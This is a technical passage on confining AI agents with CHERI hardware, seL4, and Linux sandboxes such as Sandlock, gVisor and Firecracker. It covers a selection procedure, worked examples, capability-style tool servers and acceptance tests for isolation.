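The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory paid teams from industry and universities to move real software to CHERI. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes the results. The laboratory received 29 proposals and gave contracts to 15 teams. Each team had a Morello board, up to 12 months and a technical partner who checked the work. The teams chose their own software, including drone libraries, a smart camera, a web stack and a Python interpreter. Eleven used CheriBSD, one used Linux, and three ran their code directly on the hardware. Each team wrote a final report, and Faily sorted passages from the reports into themes until further reports added no new ones.

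The teams met six kinds of obstacle.

| Obstacle | Example from the teams |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | a Python package wouldn't install because nobody had ported NumPy and SciPy to CheriBSD |
| Scarce knowledge | instructions were out of date, and compartments had few worked examples |
| Missing tools | the debugger couldn't link crashes inside compartments to the source code |
| Performance | a remote-call library at times lost 35% of its throughput |
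| Unstable platform | ported drivers crashed the CheriBSD kernel |
| Assumptions in old code | a build tool misjudged the processor because its pointers were 128 bits wide |

Changing the code was rarely the main problem. One team added or changed 49 lines in a library of 216,650 lines, though teams sometimes took a long time to find the lines to change. Teams also found that CHERI's compilers and debuggers caught memory errors that other tools missed.

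Faily also warns of new risks. The compiler's default settings favour compatibility over protection, and compartments can leak information through C++ objects they share. CHERI's open-source software is difficult to certify because it lacks the requirements documents and test plans needed under aviation standards. A processor exception can also stop a safety-critical program.

The study is the best independent evidence on what adoption takes, but it has limits. One researcher analysed all the reports, commercial restrictions prevented him from quoting them, and he collected no common measurements. Some of the obstacles are specific to a prototype board. Faily also writes that nobody plans to add protection for freed memory to CHERI, although CheriBSD now includes this protection. For agents, the missing Python packages are probably the most serious finding, because a coding agent may need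 a package that its operator has never heard of.

### A procedure for choosing

The steps below go roughly from cheap to expensive, so that an operator can drop a design before paying to test it.

1. **Rule out unavailable hardware.** Ask suppliers about quantity, delivery date and maximum memory. Without a suitable CHERI processor, only software capabilities and ordinary Linux remain. If seL4 can't start on the machine or lacks an essential driver, drop seL4 too. A hybrid design has to pass both checks.
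2. **Fix the boundary between agents.** List which agents must not read each other's data. Agents of different customers shouldn't depend on one large kernel, which favours software or hybrid capabilities. If all the agents work for one owner and may share a kernel, hardware capabilities on CheriBSD can be enough.
3. **Find native code that must share memory.** Look for C and C++ libraries that a program calls hundreds of thousands of times a second, near the break-even rate estimated earlier, or that nobody can afford to separate. Cross off any that compile to WebAssembly or that someone will rewrite in Rust. If nothing remains, software capabilities are enough. If something does, choose hardware capabilities where agents may share a kernel and a hybrid where they may not.
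4. **Test the loading rate.** Load and remove a trivial program at the expected peak rate. If programs change only with a software update, seL4 with Microkit works well, as does CHERIoT RTOS on a microcontroller. Several changes a minute favour CheriBSD or Linux, unless the operator can write and maintain a launcher for seL4. A hybrid can currently offer a fixed number of guests.
5. **Count what must be trusted.** If a large kernel is the most worrying item on the list, choose software capabilities. If C code in the tool servers and runtimes is worse, choose hardware capabilities, and if both are serious, a hybrid. If the accelerator's driver comes first, none of the three designs helps much, and separate accelerators would be a better use of the money.
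6. **Measure what is left.** Replay a typical day's work on each remaining design. If wider pointers use more time or memory than the budget allows, choose software capabilities. If messages between processes take a noticeable share of the processor, hardware capabilities or a hybrid may be faster. An emulator can show that a program runs on CHERI but not how fast it would run on a chip.
7. **Decide, and record what would reverse the decision.** If several designs remain, take the one with the fewest mechanisms, because someone has to configure and check each of them. If none remains, use ordinary Linux isolation and put the effort into the tool servers.

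### Four machines

The table applies the steps to four examples. It leaves out measurement, which needs the actual machine.

| | Robot | Microcontroller | Research system | Cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI processor | boards only | one chip, supply uncertain | already owned | none |
| Main boundary | agents and safety controller | one component and another | one agent and another | one customer and another |
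| Native code sharing memory | little | all of it | runtimes and libraries | runtimes and libraries |
| Changes to programs | between missions | with new firmware | in a few fixed places | ten loads a minute |
| First item to check | safety controller | allocator | modified kernel | host kernel |
| Choice | software | hardware | hybrid | neither |

The robot has two or three agents that plan its work and a safety controller that stops the motors when a person comes too close. The controller must keep working even after an attacker takes over an agent. On seL4, the controller can run as a small native program, while the agents run in a Linux guest that has no capability to the motors. Strict time limits would require the MCS kernel, which has fewer proofs. The operator can avoid the MCS kernel by giving the controller the highest priority, so that seL4 runs it whenever it has work to do.

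Engineers are already trying similar arrangements. According to the seL4 Foundation's programme, DornerWorks has put seL4 on a small throwable reconnaissance robot. Trusted ST has early versions of ROS2, a common robotics framework, running on seL4 both natively and inside a reduced Linux. Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, has written a manual for building safety functions that could pass certification. Developers following it first build the machine's main function, then the safety function, and then protect the safety function against corrupted memory and faulty inputs or outputs. These examples show that the approach is workable, but none provides evidence from long use in the field.

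The choice for the robot would change if the agents needed an accelerator that the IOMMU couldn't confine. The controller should then move to a separate chip, and a CHERIoT microcontroller would be a good candidate.

The microcontroller might hold signing keys for agents that run elsewhere, and several suppliers provide its components. seL4 can't run on it because the chip has no memory management unit. CHERIoT RTOS can isolate the components from each other, and a supplier can replace a component in a firmware update. If components had to change without a restart, the operator would need a larger processor with seL4 and a launcher.

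Suppose the research system is a Morello board running a handful of agents that distrust one another. Running each agent in its own CheriBSD guest on CHERI-seL4, as described earlier, lets the researchers study compartments inside an agent. An experimental, unverified kernel is tolerable in a laboratory that holds no customer data. If the researchers needed more agents than the board's memory could hold as guests, plain CheriBSD with one process per agent would be better.

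The cloud server is the reference host running several customers' agents. Their tools need Linux, and the operator can't buy a server with CHERI. seL4 could host Linux guests, but the operator would have to solve the start-up problem, do without seL4's proofs when using several cores, and build a launcher that can start ten agents a minute. For now the best choice is to run the agents without hardware or software capabilities underneath them. A maintained seL4 system that used all the server's cores and created Linux guests on demand would reverse that choice. Carrels is a step towards such a system, though its published results are only preliminary.

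### Sandlock, gVisor and small virtual machines

Without a capability kernel or processor, the operator still has three reasonable ways to confine agents on Linux.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox that needs no administrator rights. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the Linux kernel fixed rules about which files, ports and system calls the command may use. A supervisor, which is a separate program outside the sandbox, makes the decisions that depend on what happens later. For example, when the command tries to connect to a host, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so another thread can't swap the address between the check and the connection.

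gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent and Linux. A small virtual machine, such as one managed by Firecracker, gives the agent its own Linux kernel.

| | Sandlock | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | about 6 ms | about 200 ms | about 100 ms |
| Average starts in progress, at 58 a second | 0.35 | 12 | 6 |
| Compatibility | common build tools ran unmodified | agents and browsers run, some with special settings | ordinary Linux programs, but needs hardware virtualisation |
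| What an attacker must defeat | the host kernel or the supervisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host kernel | the guest kernel, then the virtual machine manager and host kernel |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the times for the other two are rough. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. The second row multiplies each time by the 58 short-lived processes that the reference host starts every second. At that rate, starting a new gVisor sandbox for every command would take a lot of time. Starting one for every agent would take much less, because ten starts a minute at 200 ms each total two seconds.

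*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) shows OpenClaw and two other agent programs running in separate gVisor sandboxes. It also shows Chrome, Docker and language models on Nvidia graphics processors running inside gVisor. The demonstration is on gVisor's own website, but it includes the full commands, so an operator can repeat it. Some of the setup took extra work. Docker needed permission to use raw network sockets, and one group of services needed fixed network addresses because gVisor's networking didn't work with Docker's usual way of looking up names. Giving a sandbox access to the graphics processor also exposes the host's Nvidia driver.

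All three options depend on the host's Linux kernel to keep A's data from B. They differ in how much of that kernel an attacker can reach and what the attacker must break first. Sandlock's own code is only about 7,000 lines, but a hostile program still makes most of its system calls directly to the host kernel. Wang and Zheng therefore recommend small virtual machines when tenants may attack one another. They also say Sandlock's memory limits suit buggy programs better than hostile ones.

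On the cloud server, the operator can give each agent a small virtual machine and use Sandlock inside it to confine each command. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later, which the operator can install in the guest whatever the host runs. If a malicious package breaks out of Sandlock and takes over the guest kernel, it can reach that agent's data, but it would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the other agents' data.

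### A tool server that survives a migration

The operator can add capability-based tool servers to this arrangement now. A connected socket on Linux, which a program holds as a file descriptor, can do the job of a badged endpoint on seL4. Here is the mail permission from earlier, for an agent that runs as a process on the host:

1. The launcher creates a pair of connected sockets for this one permission. It gives one end to the mail server, together with the same record as before.
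2. The launcher starts the agent in a sandbox with no network access and gives it the other end. It then closes its own copies of both.
3. The agent writes its request to its socket. The server finds the record from the socket on which the request arrived, and handles the request as it would on seL4.
4. When the task ends, the server deletes the record and closes its end. The agent's end stops working, and so does any copy that the agent gave to a helper.

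An agent in its own virtual machine can't receive a descriptor directly from the host. The launcher can instead give the machine a virtual socket connection for each permission, with a small forwarding program inside it. gVisor must be configured to let a sandboxed program use the host's sockets.

| | Linux now | seL4 later |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | one end of a socket | an endpoint capability |
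| How the server identifies the permission | by the socket | by the badge |
| How access ends | the server closes its end | the launcher revokes the badge |
| Code to replace | sending, receiving and launching | – |
| Code to keep | records, checks and message format | the same |

The server will be easier to move to seL4 if its messages contain no Linux file paths, user IDs or process IDs. It should also receive documents as copied data instead of open files, because seL4 has no file descriptors. If the operator moves to CheriBSD, the server can keep its sockets, and the main job is to recompile it as pure-capability code.

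Tool servers can also confine their own tools. Wang and Zheng suggest that a long-running server start each tool call as a separate process with its own Sandlock policy. A document converter could then read one input file and have no network access, even though the server itself can access both files and the network.

### Acceptance tests

Faily found that the defence teams mostly tested whether their software still worked and did little security testing. An operator should run the four tests below before agents go live and again after every change to the kernel, launcher or tool servers. The tests should use small hostile programs, because a language model may not try the forbidden action.

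Tests of denied access should pair every forbidden action with a similar one that the policy allows, because if both fail, the system may just be broken. Wang and Zheng's ten checks are a good template. They include reading inside and outside the permitted directories, connecting to a permitted and a forbidden host, starting too many processes, and exceeding the memory limit. On seL4, the tests should also include a program that invokes every slot number in its range. On CHERI, they should include one that reads the last byte of a buffer and then the byte after it, compiled with the same settings as the production software. These programs should be in C or assembly, since a Python interpreter may block the action before it reaches the kernel or processor.

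**Complete revocation.** The tester gives an agent a permission and has it make as many copies as it can in its own memory, a child process, a message to a helper and a shared page. The tester then withdraws the permission and tries every copy, first at once and again a few minutes later. On CheriBSD, this shows how long pointers to freed memory keep working before a sweep removes them. On Linux, the tester also tries a file the agent opened earlier, because a new rule about a path doesn't close files that are already open. The tester repeats the test with a request in progress, having decided beforehand whether that request may finish. Other agents' permissions should still work at the end.

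**Repeated loading under memory pressure.** This test fills the machine until it has just enough memory for one more agent, then loads and removes 14,400 agents, as many as the reference host handles in a full day. After every thousand, it records free memory, capability slots, open sockets and server records, which should all return to the same level. Even a leak of one 4 KB page per removal would be visible, because it would add up to about 59 MB. Each agent should leave a distinctive string in its memory before it is removed, and the next agent should search for that string. The test also tries to load an agent that doesn't fit. The launcher should reject it, release everything it had set aside and leave the running agents unaffected.

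**Recovery from a crash.** The tester stops each tool server, driver and guest in turn while it is handling a request. On a CHERI machine, the tester also causes a bounds violation, since many bugs will appear that way there. Agents that don't use the failed component should keep working, and the others should receive an error within a set time. After the restart, the tester checks that the mail server doesn't send the same message twice. The tester then tries the permissions that the operator withdrew before the crash, because a server that reloads an old copy of its records can restore them. On the robot, the tester stops the Linux guest while the machine is moving and measures how long the safety controller takes to stop the motors.
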